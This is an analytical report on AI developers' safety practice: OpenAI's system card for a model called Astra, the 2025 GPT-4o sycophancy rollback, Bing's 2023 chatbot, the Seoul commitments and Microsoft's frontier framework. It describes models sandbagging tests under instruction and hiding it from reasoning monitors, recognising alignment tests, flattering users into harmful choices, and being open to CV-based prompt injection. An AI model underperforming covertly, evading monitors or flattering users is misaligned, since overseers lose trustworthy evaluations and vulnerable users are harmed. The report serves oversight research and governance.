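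This becomes a serious problem if a model also sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to sandbag a test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' scores dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide this, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. Astra sandbagged because it was told to, so the test is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. But the low biology scores that kept it below Critical are reliable only if it was trying.

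Other results were better. A monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught every attack on the honeypot. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while doing other work, the same kind of monitor detected this every time. Astra apparently cannot yet hide long reasoning inside text about something else.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the model's alignment is the main protection and monitoring is an extra layer. That argument depends on alignment tests, which Astra often recognises as tests. The estimates of how often it does so come from its written reasoning, which it can now control better. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it does not specify the limit.

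The High and Critical levels measure capability. OpenAI also required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, so the company could hold a model back because of its behavior.

### Bias, privacy and particular groups in the system card

The main text of Astra's system card, excluding its appendices on later products, contains 78 numbered tables and figures, which divide by subject as follows.

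| Subject | Tables and figures |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophic capabilities and safeguards against them | 27 |
| Monitorability | 22 |
| Alignment | 16 |
| Harmful requests, including tests for users under 18 | 6 |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 4 |
| Health and mental health | 2 |
| Factual errors | 1 |
| Bias or fairness between groups | 0 |
| Handling of personal data | 0 |

The top three rows account for 65 of the 78 charts, or 83%. The count is crude because OpenAI often uses several charts for one result, but those three subjects also take up most of the text.

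The card has no section on bias. The closest category, hateful content in the image tests, measures whether the model responds safely to requests for such content, not whether it treats people equally. Astra did slightly worse in that category than GPT-5.6 Sol, by a margin that OpenAI calls statistically insignificant.

OpenAI mentions privacy only briefly. For example, it says that it filters training data to reduce personal information and that its new monitor complies with its data-retention commitments. It also tests whether Astra leaks data while working for a user, which happened in 4.3% of deliberately difficult workplace tasks, but it treats these leaks as misconduct by the model.

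The card covers two groups of vulnerable users in some depth. Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas that OpenAI tests for users under 18, which include eating disorders, self-harm and sexual content. It also improved in long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. The general health scores are averages with no breakdown by sex, ethnicity or language.

The card would help the firm that sells the hiring assistant judge the risk that a dishonest applicant hides instructions in a CV. On one outside benchmark of such attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card does not show whether Astra ranks men and women alike, which Microsoft's 2022 Standard would require a product team to measure.

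OpenAI may have tested Astra for bias despite the omission. A system card covers one launch, and even on safeguards OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report. Other staff may deal with discrimination. In February 2025 OpenAI described separate platform safety teams that write its usage policies, monitor how people use its models, and act against violations. Those teams could stop a customer who uses Astra to discriminate on purpose. They would be less likely to notice a small, consistent gap in how the model ranks applicants, because someone would have to measure it.

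The card shows that OpenAI could approve its most capable model and explain the decision at length without publishing any measurement of bias. The framework's Tracked Categories do not require one. The card does not report whether another team measured bias, or whether a bad result could have delayed the release.

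## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

Astra's system card does not show whether OpenAI checks for everyday harm elsewhere in its launch process. An earlier launch gives better evidence because OpenAI explained what went wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval, often by exploiting quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of improving those answers.

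The flattery could be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, retells a case that Bloomberg reported. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them.

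### How the update produced the flattery

OpenAI updates ChatGPT by giving an existing model more training. Trainers first show it examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and the model's character depends heavily on the weight given to each.

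The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI said that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. If a user asks about a bad business plan, an honest answer might score 8 for accuracy and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.

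OpenAI called this an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said the problem arose because it paid too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't allow for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### The checks before launch

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year and had a routine for them. The table lists the steps OpenAI described and what it reported about this update.

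| Step | What OpenAI checks | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as intended | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
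| Catastrophic-risk evaluations | Dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for models that may be at the frontier | OpenAI does not say whether it ran them |
| Live trial | A small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these steps measured sycophancy. OpenAI had tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used them mostly to track progress, so a bad score would not normally have blocked a launch. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but OpenAI had not yet connected that work to the launch process.

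Running the catastrophic-risk evaluations would almost certainly have made no difference, because the Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. A model can flatter someone into stopping their medication even if it can't provide useful information about pathogens.

### Why the release went ahead

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The expert testers still did not name it as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite their vague unease because the offline tests and the live trial had given good results. A week after the launch, it said that decision was wrong.

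The live trial was poorly suited to finding this kind of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 150 people in a trial of 100,000. An update could make things worse for all of them and still raise the average rating, and some of them might give it a thumbs-up. According to Quartz (2026), users petitioned to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, and some called it their best friend. Those users were probably unusual, but people who feel that way about a model are unlikely to report its flattery as a fault.

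OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected users to find the change fairly subtle, so it made no announcement. By Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. All of its users, whom OpenAI numbered at 500 million a week, therefore had the update for roughly two days before the first correction and four days before the earlier version was fully restored.

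OpenAI's quick recovery supports the idea that a company can repair everyday harm after release, whereas it could not repair a pandemic. But restoring the old model could not undo any decisions people had made over the weekend on the updated model's advice. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the live trial looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

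OpenAI reported sycophancy tests fairly quickly, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that August. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, and a model trained this way may learn to do well on the score while flattering people in ways the score doesn't measure. The early results from live use are probably better evidence. Sycophantic replies were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users than with GPT-4o.

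OpenAI took longer to test for emotional reliance. It was still working out how to measure this when it launched GPT-5, and it added emotional reliance to its standard tests only in October, along with mental-health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. It then ran the new tests on the August version of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives that version 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health, where 1 means that no reply broke policy. An update released on 3 October scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the August scores do not mean that ChatGPT mishandled most such conversations. They do show that a serious weakness got through the launch process three months after OpenAI promised to fix it, because OpenAI did not yet have the right test.

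These conversations are rare, but ChatGPT has many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 350,000 people a week.

### Tests and launches up to 2026

OpenAI ran the enlarged set of tests on later models, including GPT-5.1. By 2026 it was also simulating long conversations with a difficult user and scoring every reply, because a model may behave well at first and give in to the user later.

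OpenAI can also test a new model on real conversations without exposing users to the model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes having the new model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then using an automatic grader to find replies that break policy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted that bad replies on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. It can find rare failures that a small trial would miss, but because it replaces only one reply, it cannot show how weeks of agreeable answers affect a person.

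The same card has a section on bias, which Astra's card lacks, but no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had a bias test two months before it released Astra, and either did not run it on Astra or did not publish the result.

A worse score does not necessarily stop a launch. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a voice model that scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for its predecessor, a drop OpenAI described as a slight regression. The August update to GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer parallel to the GPT-4o case. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its replies complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model, so the share of noncompliant replies tripled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the drop was statistically significant but that live trials found no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and said it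 would keep monitoring it and investigate why the two results differed.

In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI went ahead despite a warning from inside the company, after a live trial gave reassuring results. The 2026 decision was better founded because OpenAI counted bad replies in the live trial, whereas in 2025 it had mostly measured whether people were pleased. How reassuring the 2026 trial is depends on its size. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in about 0.05% of messages, which would be 50 in a trial of 100,000 messages. If one in a hundred replies to those messages were bad, the trial would probably contain one bad reply or none, and OpenAI could easily miss a threefold rise in the rate of bad replies.

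OpenAI also continued to correct flattery in its models after release. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that one of OpenAI's research leads listed sycophancy among the improvements when the company updated the model four weeks after its launch in May 2026. OpenAI writes system cards for models that it releases, so it is hard to tell whether its promise to block launches over behaviour has ever stopped one because of sycophancy.

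### Would a responsible-AI review have caught it?

Microsoft's sensitive-use criteria include significant psychological injury, which the behaviour OpenAI described could plausibly cause. A reviewer working from those criteria might have asked in 2024 how the team would know if ChatGPT was encouraging someone's delusions. Microsoft's Standard would then have required the team to set a measure and a pass mark before testing the product. OpenAI had a written principle against sycophancy, staff who worried about it and researchers who studied related problems, but it lacked that measure and pass mark. A review would also have let testers raise their unease with someone outside the team that wanted to launch.

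It is less clear that anyone would have sent this update to such a review. Microsoft leaves the first judgement to the product team, and OpenAI's team thought it was making a small change to personality. A yearly re-check like Microsoft's would also have been too infrequent for a model that had changed five times in under a year. A review that starts from declared uses might have missed the main one. OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

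### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft's own record is the strongest reason for doubt. The company launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, about eight months after it published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which requires impact assessments (Microsoft, 2023). That May, Microsoft (2023) wrote that responsible AI was at the centre of everything it built with the new Bing.

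The chatbot ran into problems within a week. Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions it could become repetitive or be provoked into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft's next steps suggest that this understated the problem. Around 17 February it limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day, and added filters that cut the chatbot off when people encouraged it to discuss its own feelings, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded at the time. Microsoft relaxed the limits over the following weeks.

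The same post reported that 71% of ratings on Bing's answers were thumbs-up. Microsoft's users were mostly pleased with a product that had a serious fault, as OpenAI's were two years later. This is another reason to distrust user approval as a measure of this kind of harm.

Bing is only one case. It shows that a company can have a responsible-AI review and still release a badly behaved chatbot, but not how many other problems the reviewers prevented or whether they had foreseen this one. Microsoft argued that it could not build such a product "solely in the lab", so it may have expected some trouble and accepted it. If so, better tests would not have changed the outcome, just as testers did not change the outcome at OpenAI.

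Microsoft limited the damage by starting with a preview for selected people, although they were in more than 169 countries. OpenAI sent its update to everyone within two days. Users noticed the problem almost at once, so a slower release would probably have helped more than any single test.

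## The Seoul commitments and why Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in 2025

Microsoft had no frontier safety framework when it launched the Bing chatbot, and it published one only two years later. Microsoft and Amazon had both promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That promise best explains why both frameworks appeared in February 2025, though it doesn't explain why neither company acted sooner.

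### What the companies promised

The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 companies. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

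All 16 companies made the same promises, which are set out in AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. It must check whether a model has crossed a threshold, or how close it is, and decide beforehand what it will do if it has. If it cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It must also publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France.

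The promise to stop leaves companies wide discretion over when to do so, though AWSInsider (2024), a news site about Amazon's cloud business, described it as an agreement to kill AI systems that are beyond saving. For example, if a company's threshold is a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it may still release a model that can do this if it judges that refusals and filters keep the risk below the threshold. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its own government "as appropriate", and explain how it chose its thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them.

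The companies also affirmed a list of good practices. Some of these are as close to responsible-AI review as to catastrophic-risk assessment, such as helping users recognise AI-generated audio and video, and researching risks to society. But a company could keep the promise to publish a framework without mentioning fairness or privacy.

### From the first policies to February 2025

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, less than a year before the Seoul summit. The table shows how they spread.

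| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic pilots the first framework |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| August 2024 | METR finds detailed policies at three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| February 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere publish frameworks |
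| 10 February 2025 | The Paris summit opens, which is the deadline |
| 20 February 2025 | Date on xAI's draft framework |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with frameworks |
| December 2025 | METR still counts twelve |

Other companies joined the commitments after Seoul. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that the UK government had updated the list to include many more Chinese companies. METR counts four additions, which makes 20 signatories.

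The number of frameworks rose from three to twelve in about seven months, then stayed at twelve for the rest of 2025 even though models kept improving. If companies had been publishing in response to more capable models, the number should have kept rising after the deadline, although most companies willing to publish may already have done so.

### The deadline as an explanation

Microsoft wrote that its framework "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments, and Amazon called its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* consistent with its endorsement of them. The timing is better evidence of the commitments' influence than this wording, because a company writing a document for a summit is likely to mention the summit. The file name of Amazon's framework includes what look like the dates of its last drafts, 7 and 9 February, and the Paris summit opened on 10 February.

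The deadline alone does not explain why companies published frameworks, because not all 16 original signatories met it. Three already had detailed policies in August 2024, by METR's count, so the deadline could have influenced only the other 13. Seven of those had a framework by March 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. xAI's was a draft dated ten days after the summit opened.

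The other six did less. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM only summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai published no framework, so they missed the deadline set by the summit in France.

Some companies published frameworks without a deadline to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the commitments existed. Magic, which builds coding models, had a readiness policy by August 2024, although it was not one of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul.

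Companies could therefore publish without making the promise, and could break the promise without a formal penalty. The deadline explains why those that intended to publish did so within a few weeks of each other. It doesn't explain as well why Microsoft and Amazon kept the promise and Mistral did not. Microsoft and Amazon may have kept it because their government and large corporate customers expect such documents and they already employ people who write them, though IBM has similar customers and staff and published only a summary.

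### Neither company had a leading model of its own

The most capable models that Microsoft and Amazon sold came from other developers. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that had built nothing of that kind might reasonably have thought it had little to assess.

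Amazon's framework supports this explanation because it covers only frontier models that Amazon develops. In its report to the OECD, Amazon says that it uses the framework to classify risks in its own Nova models. The first full evaluation under the framework came in July 2025, five months after Amazon published the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) assessed the most capable Nova model.

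Microsoft's position was similar. It said in its framework that many of the models it develops and uses are built for speed and efficiency instead of advanced capabilities. The framework's tests apply only to models that Microsoft's teams are trying to push to the frontier, that the company expects to have frontier capabilities, or that were trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

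Microsoft and Amazon had not clearly joined the leading developers by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, and neither is among them. The institute selected companies by their models' positions on a public leaderboard, their continued investment in frontier systems, and region.

Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025 and were still missing from the institute's list 17 months later. Their absence is good evidence that they lacked leading models, but it weakens the idea that acquiring one prompted them to publish. Cohere, Naver and G42 also published frameworks, and they aren't on the list either.

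The lack of a leading model is therefore a better explanation for why Microsoft and Amazon delayed than for why they published in 2025. It does not fully explain the delay either, because a framework is supposed to be ready before a dangerous model exists. Microsoft made this point itself when it wrote that its approach would identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerged, and it could have said the same in 2023.

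### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft may also have had less freedom than Amazon to build a leading model. According to press reports, its contract with OpenAI limited its own work on general AI until late 2025. If so, Microsoft's staff had little reason to spend 2023 writing thresholds for models the company was not free to develop.

The dates are a problem for this explanation. Microsoft published its framework in February 2025, months before the limits ended. If the contract had been delaying the framework, Microsoft should have published it later. The contract also cannot explain why Amazon published in the same month, since Amazon was not a party to it.

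The reported limits applied to the models Microsoft could build, but Microsoft was selling products based on OpenAI's models throughout this period. The Seoul commitments cover deployment as well as development. Microsoft could have published a policy on the models it deployed at any time, whatever its contract said about training new ones.

The contract therefore helps explain why Microsoft lacked a leading model, but it probably had little effect on when the company published its framework.

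### Existing programmes and other companies' tests

Microsoft and Amazon may have thought their existing work was enough. Executives at both companies presented the commitments as a continuation of earlier work. On the day they signed, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, began his statement with the AI work Microsoft had started in 2016. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, called the commitments in many ways the culmination of a "multi-year effort" to establish global norms.

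The frameworks fit this view. Microsoft describes its framework as part of a broader AI governance programme that applies to every model and system it develops or deploys. Amazon says its framework complements its work on the eight dimensions of responsible AI, and that it will incorporate the framework into its company-wide responsible-AI governance programme.

IBM fits this explanation most clearly. It signed the same Seoul commitments as Microsoft and Amazon and responded by describing its existing governance. Microsoft and Amazon could have done the same, but they wrote new thresholds and tests.

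By February 2025 both companies were also saying that their general programmes were not enough for these risks. Amazon wrote that severe risks from frontier models "require specialized evaluation methods and safeguards". Microsoft wrote that assessing individual models was necessary but not sufficient. Smith had said something similar in Seoul and added that the industry must keep adapting its policies and frameworks. These statements may reflect a change of mind or what companies write once they have agreed to produce such a document, so they are weak evidence of what anyone at either company believed in 2023.

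As a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon joined later, Microsoft at least had the chance to learn how the laboratories worked. Ignorance therefore probably does not explain its delay.

The evidence that the companies relied on their partners' assessments is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks, so Microsoft and Amazon may have thought a second assessment of the same models would be redundant. Amazon's framework covers only the models it develops, which is consistent with this explanation because it leaves other developers to assess the models they offer on Amazon's cloud. But Amazon may just as well have limited the framework to models it could fully test or was willing to take responsibility for.

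Most likely, Microsoft and Amazon saw little urgency while other companies built and tested the best models they sold, and the Seoul deadline then gave them a reason to act. If so, their frameworks should satisfy most of the commitments without going much further.

### How outside raters score the frameworks

METR's comparison gives the most favourable picture. METR checks for nine elements that the early policies shared, such as capability thresholds, protection against theft of the model and conditions for halting deployment. In the December 2025 version of the comparison, Microsoft's framework has all nine and Amazon's has all but a condition for halting development. Amazon published its framework around the deadline but left out part of what it had promised. It commits not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold until it has suitable safeguards, but the Seoul signatories had agreed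 that in the extreme they would not develop such a model either.

METR records whether an element is present and does not endorse the policies it lists. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group criticised the risk thresholds of all the companies, including Microsoft, as vague and incomplete.

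The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a research non-profit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has yet named.
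- Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk.
- Risk treatment covers its safeguards and how it checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

The table gives the scores for Microsoft and Amazon alongside the two highest scorers and the lowest.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
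| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Microsoft and Amazon both match the overall median, and both score higher on safeguards and governance than on finding and measuring risks. Microsoft's 7% for risk identification ties for the lowest of the twelve. No company commits to a process for discovering new kinds of danger, although Amazon gets a little credit for indicating that its red-teaming might reveal some.

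These scores are lower than an ordinary exam would give. A criterion earns 10% if a company barely mentions it, 25% if the company partly addresses it and 50% if the company covers it moderately well. A framework that partly addressed all 65 criteria would score 25%, a higher score than ten of the twelve companies received. Microsoft can therefore have all nine of METR's elements and still score 18%. Firm promises also earn more than phrases such as "we may consider".

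SaferAI's standard is demanding, but other companies' frameworks suggest that much higher scores are possible. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times what Microsoft and Amazon each scored.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which published first, score highest. Both had revised their frameworks by the time SaferAI scored them, so their scores don't clearly show that frameworks written for the deadline were worse. Magic also published before the deadline but scored only 11%, and G42, one of the companies that signed in Seoul, came third with 24%.

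Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's result should be treated with caution. METR gave Amazon feedback while Amazon was drafting its framework. Few organisations specialise in these policies, and some of them advise the companies whose work they later compare.

### What a score cannot measure

SaferAI scored only the frameworks, not system cards or other publications, so its scores may miss some of what companies do. This probably matters for Microsoft, which leaves many risks to its broader governance programme. The impact assessments and release criteria in its Responsible AI Standard count towards its score only if the framework describes them. OpenAI's detailed account of Astra would not have raised its score either.

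A company may also do less than it promises. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, which is similar to a system card. Its draft framework had included numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds and that xAI removed the thresholds from the final version.

A company may keep a promise that is inadequate. SaferAI checks whether a framework sets a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. Its researchers also had to judge whether a criterion was "partly" or "moderately" addressed, and they acknowledge that others might disagree. The choice of evidence can also change the rankings. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that considers a wider range of company practices, gave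 Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 18% for Microsoft and Amazon may be out of date. Companies also revise their frameworks, and they have been especially prone to weaken promises to stop. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what their competitors do. In the first version of its framework, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, while Amazon had promised only to hold back the release.

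## How Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework works

Microsoft revised its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2026 but kept its promise to pause. The larger changes were to the start of the process, where the company decides which models to test and how often. Microsoft screens a model on benchmarks, assesses it in more depth, scores its risk, applies safeguards and assesses it again before executives make a decision. If the screening shows no sign of frontier ability, Microsoft skips the remaining steps and handles the model under its responsible-AI programme alone.

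### Screening for early signs

Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It doesn't test every model for them. It first looks for "leading indicators", general abilities that tend to appear before the dangerous ones. It tests six:

- general reasoning
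- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long documents
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Threat models connect these abilities to real attacks. For each scenario, Microsoft identifies the technical bottlenecks, the steps where an attacker would probably get stuck. For example, someone growing a pathogen might have to work out why a series of laboratory experiments had failed. If a model is poor at scientific reasoning, the screening can rule out that scenario early, and Microsoft saves the resource-intensive tests for models that might help an attacker.

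Staff run the screening during pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), when pre-training ends, after the later stages of training, and before release. They repeat it at least every six months because new tools and further training can make a released model more capable. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early warning currently available, and it intends to move towards testing directly for the dangerous capabilities.

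### The deeper assessment and the score

A model that shows frontier capabilities gets the deeper assessment. Testers measure the dangerous capability itself and try to elicit the model's full ability. They record their assumptions and any doubts about whether the method works. Microsoft may bring in outside evaluators, and since 2026 internal experts independent of the model's developers have decided whether to do so. Assessors may also consider factors outside the model, such as safeguards in the surrounding system.

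They then score the model on each capability. The table condenses Microsoft's definitions for the three capabilities that have levels.

| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberoperations | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Refuses, or gives only public information | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour |
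| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple attacks such as phishing for a low-skilled person | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of work, but needs a person to fix complex errors |
| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with a science education with a known one | Gives meaningful help to a low-to-medium-skilled person with a highly disruptive attack | Completes general tasks worth multiple days and fixes complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert |
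| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or lets experts use new strategies against hardened targets | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost |

Microsoft uses descriptions instead of numerical thresholds because the science of testing is still young and models differ, which leaves a lot to assessors' judgement. For example, if a model raises an expert's chance of making a known weapon from 50% to 60%, assessors could reasonably call that "some assistance". If it does the same for a science graduate, they have to decide whether the increase is a "meaningful uplift", which determines whether the model needs extra review.

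A model meets the definition of the Low level for CBRN if it "does not respond" to questions about weapons, so a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens could be rated Low because it refuses to share that knowledge. Elicitation is supposed to prevent this in the score before safeguards, but after safeguards the same model could be rated Low because of its refusals.

### From the score to a release

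Microsoft may deploy models rated Low or Medium "in line with Responsible AI Program requirements", which connects the framework to the company's older responsible-AI review. Responsible-AI staff then handle everything else about the model, including the remaining risks that a Medium rating permits.

A model rated Medium may give an expert some help in developing a known CBRN threat. Microsoft may reasonably judge that an expert who needs only a little help is not much more dangerous with it. But the sensitive-use reviewers, who handle the next stage of review, by Microsoft's description include no biologists or chemists, so none of them is well placed to notice if that judgement is wrong.

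High and Critical models need further review and safeguards. For a High model, security must be able to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders from stealing the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Microsoft's examples include encrypting the weights and letting only core researchers and the safety and security teams access them. For a Critical model, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. It acknowledges that security practices for such models need more work.

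The safeguards against misuse are refusal training, monitoring for abuse, instructions for customers, and releasing the model to trusted users first. Staff then assess the model again. If it still scores High or Critical, they must add more safeguards. If they cannot reduce the risk enough, Microsoft must pause, as it has promised.

Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. The recommendation they receive must include arguments that the remaining risk is Low or Medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. They must also check that staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do.

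The two functions also meet at senior level, where the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework. A board committee, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, oversees Microsoft's responsible-AI policies. But the framework leaves others to deal with everyday harm. Microsoft's documentation for a frontier model is meant to identify remaining risks of bias or discrimination, and the company expects whoever builds a product on the model to evaluate them. The firm with the hiring assistant would learn that the model might be biased and would have to measure the bias itself.

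### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The main differences between Microsoft's original version and the current one are as follows.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those it is optimising for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those covered by frontier AI laws, and models that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes, including other developers' |
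| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | Significantly beyond the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or beyond it in most of them | Not defined |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk |
| Tracked capabilities | Three, all with levels | Five, two of them without levels |
| Discussion of the framework itself | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
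| Publication of revisions | Where appropriate | Within 30 days if material |
| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Named as one option | Not mentioned |

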